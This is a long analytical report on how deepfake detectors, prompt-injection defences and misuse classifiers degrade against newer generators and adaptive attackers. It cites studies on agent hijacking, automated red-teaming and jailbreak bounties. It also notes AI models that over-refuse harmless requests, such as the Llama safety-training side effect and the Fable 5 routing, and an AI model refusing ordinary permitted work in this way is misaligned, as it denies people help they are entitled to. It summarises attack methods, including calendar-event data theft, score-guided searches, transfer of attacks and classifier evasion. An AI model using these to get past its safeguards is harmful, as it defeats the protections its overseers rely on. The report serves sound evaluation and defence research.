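RINE and B-Free are specialised detectors, while Gemma 3 and Grok 4.1 Fast are general AI models that the researchers asked to judge each image. RINE lost 35 points in about two and a half years, or roughly 14 points a year. The detectors wrongly flagged a fairly steady share of real photographs over time. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that social media images of every kind had changed in ways that confused the detectors, for example through heavier compression.

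It still does not isolate the effect of ageing. RINE was published in 2024 and B-Free in 2025, so the early images are older than the detectors, and some resemble their training images. The kinds of images people post and report may also have changed along with the generators. The labels contain errors too. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 91% of the labels for AI-generated images.

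These detectors were also weak on real posts from the start. Over the whole period, RINE flagged 30.5% of genuine photographs as fake. By late 2025, its accuracy was 54.0%, where guessing would score about 50%. A certified product would presumably start out better, but its owner would have the same difficulty noticing a decline, because the false alarm rate hardly changed.

### How good any detector could be

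The declines described so far are those of particular detectors, but even an ideal detector would fail if fakes became statistically identical to genuine material. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) describes a limit on how well any detector can perform as fakes and genuine material become more alike. The paper is about text, but the mathematics applies equally to faces and voices.

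The limit uses total variation distance, or TV, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Take any set E of possible inputs, such as all videos with a certain kind of blur at the jaw. Compare the probability that a fake falls in E with the probability that a genuine item does. TV is the largest difference that any choice of E can produce:

TV = max over E of |P(fake in E) − P(genuine in E)|

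It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector with a fixed threshold also defines a set, namely the inputs that it flags. The probability that a fake falls in this set is the true positive rate, TPR, and the probability that a genuine item does is the false positive rate, FPR. The difference between them cannot exceed the largest difference possible, so:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

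Since TPR also cannot exceed 1, the highest possible curve of TPR against FPR starts at TV, rises in a straight line and becomes flat at 1. The area under it is the highest possible AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV = 0.1, a detector that rejects 1% of genuine users can catch at most 11% of fakes, and its AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. More training data or computing power cannot raise these limits. A detector can catch 90% of fakes while rejecting 1% of genuine users only if TV is at least 0.89. In spoof-testing terms, APCER and BPCER must add up to at least 1 − TV.

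The bound predicts that detection will fail only if we also assume that better generators reduce the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* offers some evidence for this assumption. In an artificial language simple enough for TV to be calculated exactly, larger models produced text with a smaller TV from the original. Estimated TV also fell with model size for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. But the paper acknowledges that estimating the true TV of real text from a limited number of samples is extremely hard, so nobody can tell how close today's generators are to the limit.

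### Many samples from one source

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the bound but argues that it applies to a single item. An investigator who suspects that a program runs a social media account can examine hundreds of its posts. If all of them come from the same source, small differences from human writing add up across the posts.

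Suppose 55% of fake posts and 45% of genuine posts contain some stylistic quirk, and the two groups don't otherwise differ. Then TV is 0.1, and a single post gives almost no evidence of whether it is fake. But in a set of 100 posts, about 55 will have the quirk if they are all fake and about 45 if they are all genuine, with a standard deviation of about 5 in each case. Counting the posts with the quirk gives an AUROC of about 0.92 for sets of 100 and more than 0.99 for sets of 400.

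Chakraborty and colleagues prove the general result for independent samples. As the number n increases, the TV between n fakes and n genuine items approaches 1 exponentially fast, unless the two distributions are exactly the same. If the TV for one item is δ, the number of items that the best possible detector needs for an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to:

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

Halving the difference δ between fakes and genuine items quadruples the number of samples needed, so going from δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.01 multiplies it by 100. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, notes that the result extends to samples that depend on one another.

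How much this helps depends on who collects the samples. A social media company has an account's whole history, but a bank that checks a new customer usually has one short recording. The detector of Richings and colleagues uses up to 50 frames from a recording. Neighbouring frames share the same face, light and software, so 50 frames provide much less evidence than 50 separate videos. A criminal who opens 400 accounts gives the bank 400 recordings, but the bank would first have to work out that they came from the same person.

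### Stale detectors and indistinguishable fakes

A detector can miss new fakes because it has not learned their flaws or because the fakes have no flaws left to learn, and its score alone does not show which. For example, the best result that Fontana and colleagues measured on an unseen dataset was 0.594, almost exactly the most that any detector could achieve with a TV of 0.1. But their detector may have been far from the best possible, so the fakes may have been easier to tell from genuine images than a TV of 0.1 implies.

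The way to find out is to train a detector on the new fakes and test it again. In three of the studies, researchers did so:

| Study | AUROC before training on the newer fakes | AUROC after training on them |
|---|---|---|
| Richings and colleagues | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Fontana and colleagues, best configuration | 52.8% | 93.2% |
| Pellegrini and colleagues, DINOv2 | 94.6% | 99.3% |

The last two rows are rough comparisons because their second figures are averages that include older fakes. The first row is a direct comparison because both detectors were tested on the same version 2.0 test set. The older detector's performance declined because its training was out of date. The fakes it missed still had flaws, and a detector of the same design found them after training on suitable examples.

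Since TPR − FPR can never exceed TV, any detector's results give a minimum value for TV. The older detector caught 64.2% of the version 2.0 fakes and rejected 4.2% of the genuine videos, so TV had to be at least about 0.60. The newer one caught 99.2% and rejected 0.3%, which raises the minimum to about 0.99. The two kinds of video therefore hardly overlapped, though the older detector's results alone would have allowed for a good deal of overlap. Some of the separation may come from differences in how the dataset's makers recorded and processed the videos, which a criminal's fakes would not necessarily share.

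The detector could find flaws in individual frames, without comparing frames over time. On version 2.0, its first stage, which sees only individual frames, sorted videos into genuine ones and three types of fake with 91.1% accuracy. Adding the second stage raised this to 94.1%. The newer fakes were no harder to detect than the older ones for a detector that had trained on them, with an AUROC of 99.8% against 99.7%. In this dataset, half a year of progress had not brought the fakes measurably closer to the theoretical limit.

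Richings and colleagues assume that deepfakes will continue to contain flaws a machine can learn, and they regard this assumption as the most important limitation of their work. If deepfakes stop containing such flaws, retraining will not help, and the only remaining defences will be those that verify where a recording came from.

Chrysidis and colleagues did not train a detector on the later social media images, so it remains unclear whether their detectors would recover completely or only in part with new training data.

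Staleness is the lesser problem because retraining can fix it, but a stale detector still lets criminals in. The detector that reached 99.8% had trained on more than 5,000 fakes made with the same programs as those in the test. A bank facing a new generator may have only a handful of examples, and fakes like those in version 2.0 could keep getting through until its supplier collects more and retrains the detector. Retraining also creates a new version of the software, which the existing certificate doesn't cover.

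## Attackers who adapt to the detector

An adaptive attacker tries to beat a particular detector, such as a bank's liveness check, whereas the people who built the newer deepfake programs were just trying to make realistic video. Most of the evidence on how well such attacks work comes from language models, because text attacks are quick to make and test.

### Average error and worst error

Let S(a) be the probability that attack a gets past a particular detector. A fixed test draws attacks from some distribution D, such as a laboratory's list of masks or a public collection of prompts, and estimates how often they succeed on average:

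average error = E[S(a)], for a drawn from D

An adaptive attacker looks for the attack that works best. If A(b) is the set of attacks that someone with budget b could find, the relevant quantity is:

worst error = max S(a), over all a in A(b)

In spoof detection, the worst error was the highest APCER of any species within the attacker's means. When attackers adapt to the detector, the maximum also covers every variation on each species. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that the developers of several defences tested them mainly against a single injected instruction.

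Suppose that making a forgery involves ten yes-or-no choices, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and that the detector always misses one combination and always catches the rest. Its error rate is 0.1% averaged over all combinations, but 100% on the worst one. A laboratory that tests 150 combinations at random has an 86% chance of finding no forgery that gets past the detector.

How quickly an attacker finds the weak combination depends on access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker who has the detector's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can study a copy without contacting the real system. An attacker who sees only decisions has to try combinations one by one, which takes about 512 attempts on average. An attacker who also sees scores may need far fewer. If the suspicion score falls whenever one of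 the ten choices is right, the attacker needs at most 11 attempts because they can settle the choices one at a time.

Attackers can also repeat the same attack, because a language model may respond differently to the same input each time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, measured the effect of repetition on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. It tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that attacks attempting five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each, and 80% with 25 attempts. If every task had the same 57% success rate and attempts were independent, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, so the success rate must have differed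 greatly between tasks.

An adaptive test, like a spoof test, may find no successful attack only because the tester did not think of the right one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate that is meaningful only relative to a threat model, a description of the attacker the tester has in mind. For example, a 5% success rate after one attempt describes a very different detector from the same rate after 10,000 attempts.

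### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Researchers learned this first with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Nasr and colleagues recount that leading conferences published one defence after another, and that other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and showed that an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector at the same time. Anish Athalye and colleagues broke further defences in 2018, as did Florian Tramèr and colleagues in 2020.

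Honest testing can still miss a defence's weaknesses. An automated search for attacks makes small changes to an input and keeps those that help. Some defences make the classifier's responses so flat or erratic that they don't show which changes help, so the search fails even though working attacks exist. An attacker can get around this by developing the attack on an undefended model and then trying it on the defended one.

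Google DeepMind may have seen the same effect in its tests of Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports results for 24 combinations of a defence and an attack method. In 16 of them, adaptive attacks (those developed against the defended model) did at least as well as attacks developed without the defence, and in the other eight they did worse. A tester who ran only adaptive attacks would have overrated the defence in those eight, so a careful test needs both kinds.

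### Fixed and adaptive tests of language models

Nasr and colleagues examined 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules, and others prompt injection, the kind of attack used in agent hijacking. The reported attack success rates for most of them were near zero. The researchers attacked the defences with automated searches, with models trained by trial and error, and through an online competition with more than 500 participants. Most of them let through more than 90% of attacks.

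Four of the 12 defenses were separate detectors that screen text for injected instructions, so they are the closest equivalent to a spoof detector. The automated search, which had access to each detector's score and decision, succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages, and a detector strict enough to catch them would have blocked many genuine messages. The researchers still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

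Other teams have also compared fixed and adaptive attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defences on small open models. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defences for agents that browse the web. The table shows their results next to those of CAISI, Google DeepMind and one defence from the 12:

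| Study | System under attack | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* | Gemini 2.5 | 18% | Up to 94.6% |
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, average over defences | 21.7% | 41.8% |
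| Zhang and colleagues | Browser agent with SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 15.9% | 80.6% |

CAISI's comparison is the cleanest. Its staff chose an Anthropic model that resisted known hijacking attacks well and worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for it. They developed the attacks on some tasks in a simulated office and measured them on different tasks. The two percentages compare the strongest old attack with the strongest new one. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging settings they weren't designed for.

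Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that worked against Gemini 2.0. It then gave both models 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against the older one. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. But when the team searched for new attacks on Gemini 2.5, the best one stole a passport number through a shared calendar event in 94.6% of test conversations.

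The jump from 18% to 94.6% overstates the effect of adapting, because the 18% is an average over many attacks and several tools, while the 94.6% is for the best attack in one scenario. In another scenario, which used email, the best attack succeeded 53.6% of the time. The training also lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks, which was 47 percentage points lower than against Gemini 2.0 on average across three search methods and two scenarios. It fell by about 85 points for the method that adds random-looking text, but only about 29 points for the two that write ordinary sentences.

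Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of about 92% for attackers who could make at most ten attempts per web page. That average is weak evidence about adaptation, because the fixed pages had already succeeded at least 87% of the time against most of the defences. The SnapGuard result is more informative because SnapGuard had stopped most of the fixed attacks. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, and the attackers were free to change the page's appearance.

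He and colleagues measured fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable, so some of the increase in successful attacks may come from the selection. Still, a buyer who relied on the fixed benchmark would have chosen one of the three defences that looked strongest on it, and those three let through up to 50% of the adaptive attacks.

The same paper introduces RETA, a defence that trains a model to check whether each action serves the user's original request. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it less than 10% of the time. If each attack was tried on 40 cases, it succeeded at most three times, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%. RETA's developers ran the attacks themselves. They tried harder to break their defence than many earlier authors did, but the field's history is a reason to wait for others to test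 it.

Training a detector on the attacks it missed may not help much either. Zhang and colleagues retrained the detector WARD on their fixed attack pages, and it then blocked them all. But its false alarm rate on harmless versions of the same pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one kind of agent and to 76.7% for another, so it seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general.

### What better generative models add

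An adaptive attack used to need an expert who understood the defence. Generative models can do more and more of that work. A program writes an attack, tries it, reads the response and writes a better one, repeating this for as long as its owner will pay. Google DeepMind's automated methods produced highly successful attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.0 for less than $10 each. Zhang and colleagues used an open model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, to revise their web pages.

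In October 2025, people were still better than programs at adapting attacks to a defence. On a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the human participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favoured the humans because it pooled the efforts of a large group.

Nine months later, OpenAI described an attacker that did better than people. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained it through self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models learn at the same time. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned them for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and the attacker had to find new ones. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for the final training stage of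 its recent main models.

The team then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 hacking competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, roughly matched the human competitors when it could write only one attack and did better when it could query the target first. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either, and its success rate rose as it made more queries. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attacks that GPT-Red wouldn't.

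GPT-Red also found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Those models hadn't changed since their release, but the best available attacker had improved. If someone had certified one of them against the strongest automated attacks of 2025, the measured attack success rate would have been accurate for that year but too low by July 2026.

The same program can strengthen a new model. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios then fell below 4%. None of the human competitors' attacks worked when the team replayed them on GPT-5.6, so a certificate based only on those attacks would have shown a success rate of 0%. But the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on other sets of attacks and tasks that the team had kept out of training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks.

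### The gap between attacker and target

If better models make better attackers, it should be possible to predict how a defence will fare as attackers upgrade. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the attacking models' safety training so that the models would not refuse, used four published jailbreak methods, and kept the best result for each pair. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

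Attackers with higher exam scores succeeded more often, almost in a straight line when averaged over all targets. For a single target, success followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the gap between the two models' scores. If logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the typical curve was:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(attack success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When the attacker and the target have equal scores, the predicted success rate is 31%. Against a target that scores 50% on the exam, the formula predicts that an attacker scoring 35% will succeed 13% of the time, and that one scoring 62%, about the highest attacker score in the study, will succeed 51% of the time. A target that isn't changed after testing keeps the same score, so its predicted risk rises whenever attackers get a better model.

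The curve describes a typical target, but four early models in Meta's Llama series resisted attacks much better than their exam scores would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training, which also led some of the models to refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend. A developer can therefore extend a defence's useful life, though ordinary users may have more harmless requests refused.

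Exam scores are also an imperfect measure of skill at attacking. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and the two performed similarly on easy tasks in one of OpenAI's tests. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A general exam would probably not have revealed this difference. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their framework might miss a model specially trained to jailbreak. They also found that attack success correlated more strongly with an attacker's scores in the social sciences than with its scores in science and engineering, perhaps because many jailbreaks work by persuasion.

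More capable target models are not reliably harder to attack either. Google DeepMind found that models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to hijack, because injected text is also an instruction. The study therefore only weakly supports calculating how many months a particular defence will last. Its practical advice, to retest existing systems when a much stronger open model comes out, is better supported.

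### Whether real attackers have this much access

Researchers usually want to know whether anyone can break a defence, so they give the attacker advantages that a criminal may lack. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has a large amount of computing power and say that they are not measuring how hard each defence is to break. Google DeepMind attacked its model without the usage limits and monitoring that protect the public product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their competition test overstates real attackers' success because it leaves out such protections. A 90% success rate in these studies therefore does not mean that 90% of real attacks would work.

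When Google DeepMind warned Gemini 2.5 not to reveal private information, the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The drawback is that users sometimes want the model to share such information with people they trust.

Restricting what attackers know seems to help less. Two of Google DeepMind's three search methods used the probabilities behind the model's answers. The third used only the answers and did best against Gemini 2.5, so hiding the probabilities would not have stopped it. Keeping a defence's design secret gave some protection to MELON, which runs an agent twice and compares its actions. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when they knew exactly how it worked.

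Limiting the number of attempts is more promising. The best attack on Gemini 2.5 took 2,160 queries to develop. Under a limit of five attempts per account, like the one FIDO sets for remote identity checks, an attacker would need 432 accounts. But a limit on attempts works only if the attacker has to practise on the protected system. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had fooled one agent and showed them unchanged to two others that used the same defences, with average success rates of 84% to 95%. An attacker can likewise practise at any of several banks if a vendor sells them all the same liveness software.

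Public competitions and bounties for breaking deployed misuse classifiers come closer to real conditions because the attackers are outsiders. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average. With that many attempts, even a model that let through only one in 6,400 would have had a 95% chance of being hijacked at least once.

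The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always safer. This result is more useful to a buyer. Attacks that beat the more robust models were also particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, while the reverse was less common. An attacker who can't query a weaker system may therefore benefit from practising on a more robust one.

### Guarantees for a whole class of attacks

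A mathematical proof could cover every attack in a class, including those nobody has tried. Cryptographers reason this way when they define security against all attackers with limited computing power. For image classifiers, the best-known method is randomised smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight guarantee.

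The method takes an existing classifier and shows it many copies of an image, each with different random noise. The noise in every pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier gives whichever answer is most common among the copies. If somebody changes the original image slightly, the noisy copies of the new image will largely overlap with those of the old one, so the proportions of the answers can't change much. If the most common answer has probability p_a and the runner-up has probability p_b, the answer cannot change within a radius R. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the formula, in which Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution:

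R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

Suppose a detector calls 90% of the noisy copies fake and 10% genuine, and σ is 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Then R is about 0.64. The detector will still call the image fake after any changes to its pixels, as long as the square root of the sum of the squared changes is below 0.64. This guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's skill or software.

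However, the radius is small. Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A total change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by about a third of one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

*Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes the protected region as a ball centred on a clean input. This suits attacks that make tiny changes to an existing photograph, but a deepfake is a new picture and involves much larger changes. If it differs from a genuine photo of the same person by a typical 10 brightness steps per value, the distance between them is about 15, or 30 times the certified radius of 0.5. Even if the detector gave the same answer on 99% of noisy copies, extending the radius to 15 would require a noise level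 σ of about 6.5. That is several times the whole range from black to white and would make any face unrecognisable.

The guarantee also ensures only that the detector's answer stays the same within the ball, even if that answer is wrong. If the detector correctly rejects a deepfake, smoothing stops the attacker from getting that picture accepted through tiny adjustments, but the attacker can still generate another picture outside the ball. If the detector accepts a deepfake, it is guaranteed to accept all the near copies too.

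Formal guarantees are harder to obtain for language models, because a sentence can keep its meaning when every word changes. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that formal worst-case guarantees were limited to small models in toy settings. A guarantee against all deepfakes would require a mathematical definition of a deepfake, and the closest substitute now available is a collection of examples.

Developers can sometimes get a stronger guarantee by changing the system around the model. He and colleagues mention designs in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so that instructions hidden in the material can't change the plan. Like signed capture, these designs don't depend on recognising a forgery. They can't replace a detector that has to judge the untrusted material itself, such as a selfie or a request for dangerous information.

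## Classifiers that block misuse of AI models

Companies that sell access to AI models use misuse classifiers to stop customers from getting help with things such as building a chemical weapon or attacking a power grid. The best-documented examples are the Constitutional Classifiers that protect Anthropic's Claude models, because Anthropic has published how they work and what happened when people attacked them.

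### From a written policy to a blocked answer

In the method described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), engineers first write a policy, called a constitution, that lists what the model may and may not help with. For example, the policy on chemical weapons permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but prohibits help with purifying restricted ones.

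The engineers then turn the policy into training data. A language model without safety training writes and answers questions in every category, permitted and prohibited. Other programs translate and paraphrase the results, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks and invent new attacks. The engineers also add ordinary harmless text, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything that mentions chemistry. When they learn of a new danger, they can amend the policy and generate new examples without waiting for real cases of misuse.

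Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this data, one to check the user's message and one to check the model's answer. The second updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as the score reaches a threshold. The system can't wait for the full answer because the user sees each sentence as it appears. But a long harmless answer gives the score many chances to cross the threshold by accident. A later version reduced this risk by averaging scores over 16 neighbouring tokens in training, so that one odd word would not end a conversation.

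The researchers set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in a collection of jailbreak attempts while keeping false alarms within fixed limits. For instance, the classifiers could raise the false alarm rate on a collection of ordinary multi-turn conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points.

The limits have to be low because nearly all traffic is harmless. Suppose that ten of every million exchanges are attempts to get help with a weapon, and that a classifier blocks 500 exchanges, including nine of those ten. Its refusal rate is 0.05%, but 98% of the exchanges it blocks are harmless. The operator also has to run the classifiers on every exchange, so computing cost is a constraint too.

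### Three tests of the first version

Anthropic's tests focus on universal jailbreaks, techniques that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that non-experts would need reliable help with many steps to build a weapon, so a technique that extracts one answer would not get them far.

For the first test, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

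The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic could not have sold such a system, just as a bank would not install a liveness check that turned away almost half its customers. The result showed that a very strict classifier could resist a large group of attackers for two months, but not whether a classifier with a usable refusal rate could do the same.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version with a new policy on chemical weapons. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model without classifiers and required 23.7% more computation. They tested it on a fixed but varied set of machine-written jailbreak attempts, some of which used techniques they had kept out of training. The classifiers reduced the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

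The third test was open to the public. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, describes a week in February 2025 when anyone could try to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The company did not change the classifiers during the week. For the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Four participants did on the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It had announced the prizes only on the third day, which may partly explain why the successes came late.

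Finding a universal jailbreak within a week in the public test is compatible with finding none in two months in the earlier test. By the rule of thumb for zero events, finding none in 4,720 hours is compatible with a true rate of up to three in that time, or about one every 1,570 hours. The 339 participants who passed at least one question in the public test spent about 3,700 hours on it, so a single success would not have been surprising even if the second system had been as strong as the first.

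The calculation counts every hour equally, which favors the testers, because an expert can do in one hour what takes a beginner many. The attackers also got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found further weaknesses in the first design. The output classifier judged answers without seeing the questions, which attackers could exploit. The new classifiers read the question and answer together.

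That made screening more expensive, so the researchers divided the work into two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes anyway while writing its answer. By the researchers' estimate, a probe on a mid-sized open model would take about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

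final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic puts the added computing cost of the finished system at about 1%.

The team tested four designs by paying people to attack them and try to get answers to eight questions. They counted a vulnerability as serious if it let attackers get answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and as universal if it let them get answers to all eight.

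| Design | Attack queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, at one in 198,000 queries, but it also faced the fewest queries. If it had been no better than the first design, testers would have expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in that many queries, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%. If it had been no better than the third design, that chance would have been about 48%. The test therefore provides fairly good evidence of improvement over the first design and almost none of improvement over the third.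 It does establish a large reduction in computing power, with the final system needing 3.5% as much as the first design.

The zeros in the table also depend as much on the participants as on the systems. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. At the public demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a system would have a 63% chance of withstanding a test that long.

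A successful jailbreak may also be less useful than it appears, because the convoluted prompts needed to get past a classifier can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under the other. They do not find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find a third that reduces accuracy even less.

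### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for several companies, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's.

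The increase of about 40 times partly reflects which techniques were already public. The experts got past the first system with a known technique but had to invent one for the second. The institute had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then.

Protection also varied greatly by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A company that advertised the five hours without naming the subject would make the same mistake as a vendor that quotes its detector's result on the easiest species of mask.

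In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on requests for help with cyberattacks. The institute's experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Customers therefore used a version that the institute had not confirmed could resist the jailbreak. Buyers of liveness software are in a similar position when the software has changed since its letter of conformance.

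These figures do not show a trend, because they cover different companies and subjects. Hours of expert time may also become a less useful measure as programs take over the search for attacks. A defence that takes a person seven hours to break might take an automated attacker like GPT-Red a few minutes and some computing power, or the automated attacker might fail to break it at all.

OpenAI publishes less about human effort but more about its own error rates. The GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report released with the model in July 2026, describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity, much like Anthropic's probe. When they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while a second check assesses whether it is harmful. In an early test on six tasks related to new biological threats, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that testers wrote.

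The card also reports how often the model gives unsafe answers to biology questions before any classifier screens them. For the most severe requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 4.2% with GPT-5.5 to 5.7% with the main version of GPT-5.6, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. OpenAI calls the increase in unsafe answers a slight regression, which it accepted in exchange for far fewer wrongful refusals. Readers can judge that tradeoff only because the company published both rates. OpenAI says its tests show that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6.

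### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company had previously given its capabilities only to selected organisations. Anthropic relied on stricter classifiers to make the public release safe. These classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier detected one of these subjects, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead.

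Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate for its earlier system was far lower, at 0.05%, but that figure counts queries rather than sessions, so the two aren't directly comparable. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" was answered by the weaker model.

The launch announcement reports both fixed and adaptive tests. In the fixed test, an outside partner tried harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. The adaptive test, a bounty of more than 1,000 hours, produced no universal jailbreak, but a system as weak as the one in the public demonstration would pass a 1,000-hour test about three times in four. The UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal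 jailbreak in a short initial test.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that people got around the model's restriction on cyberattacks within days. Researchers at Amazon also found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. When the US government learned of Amazon's report, it imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide three days after launch.

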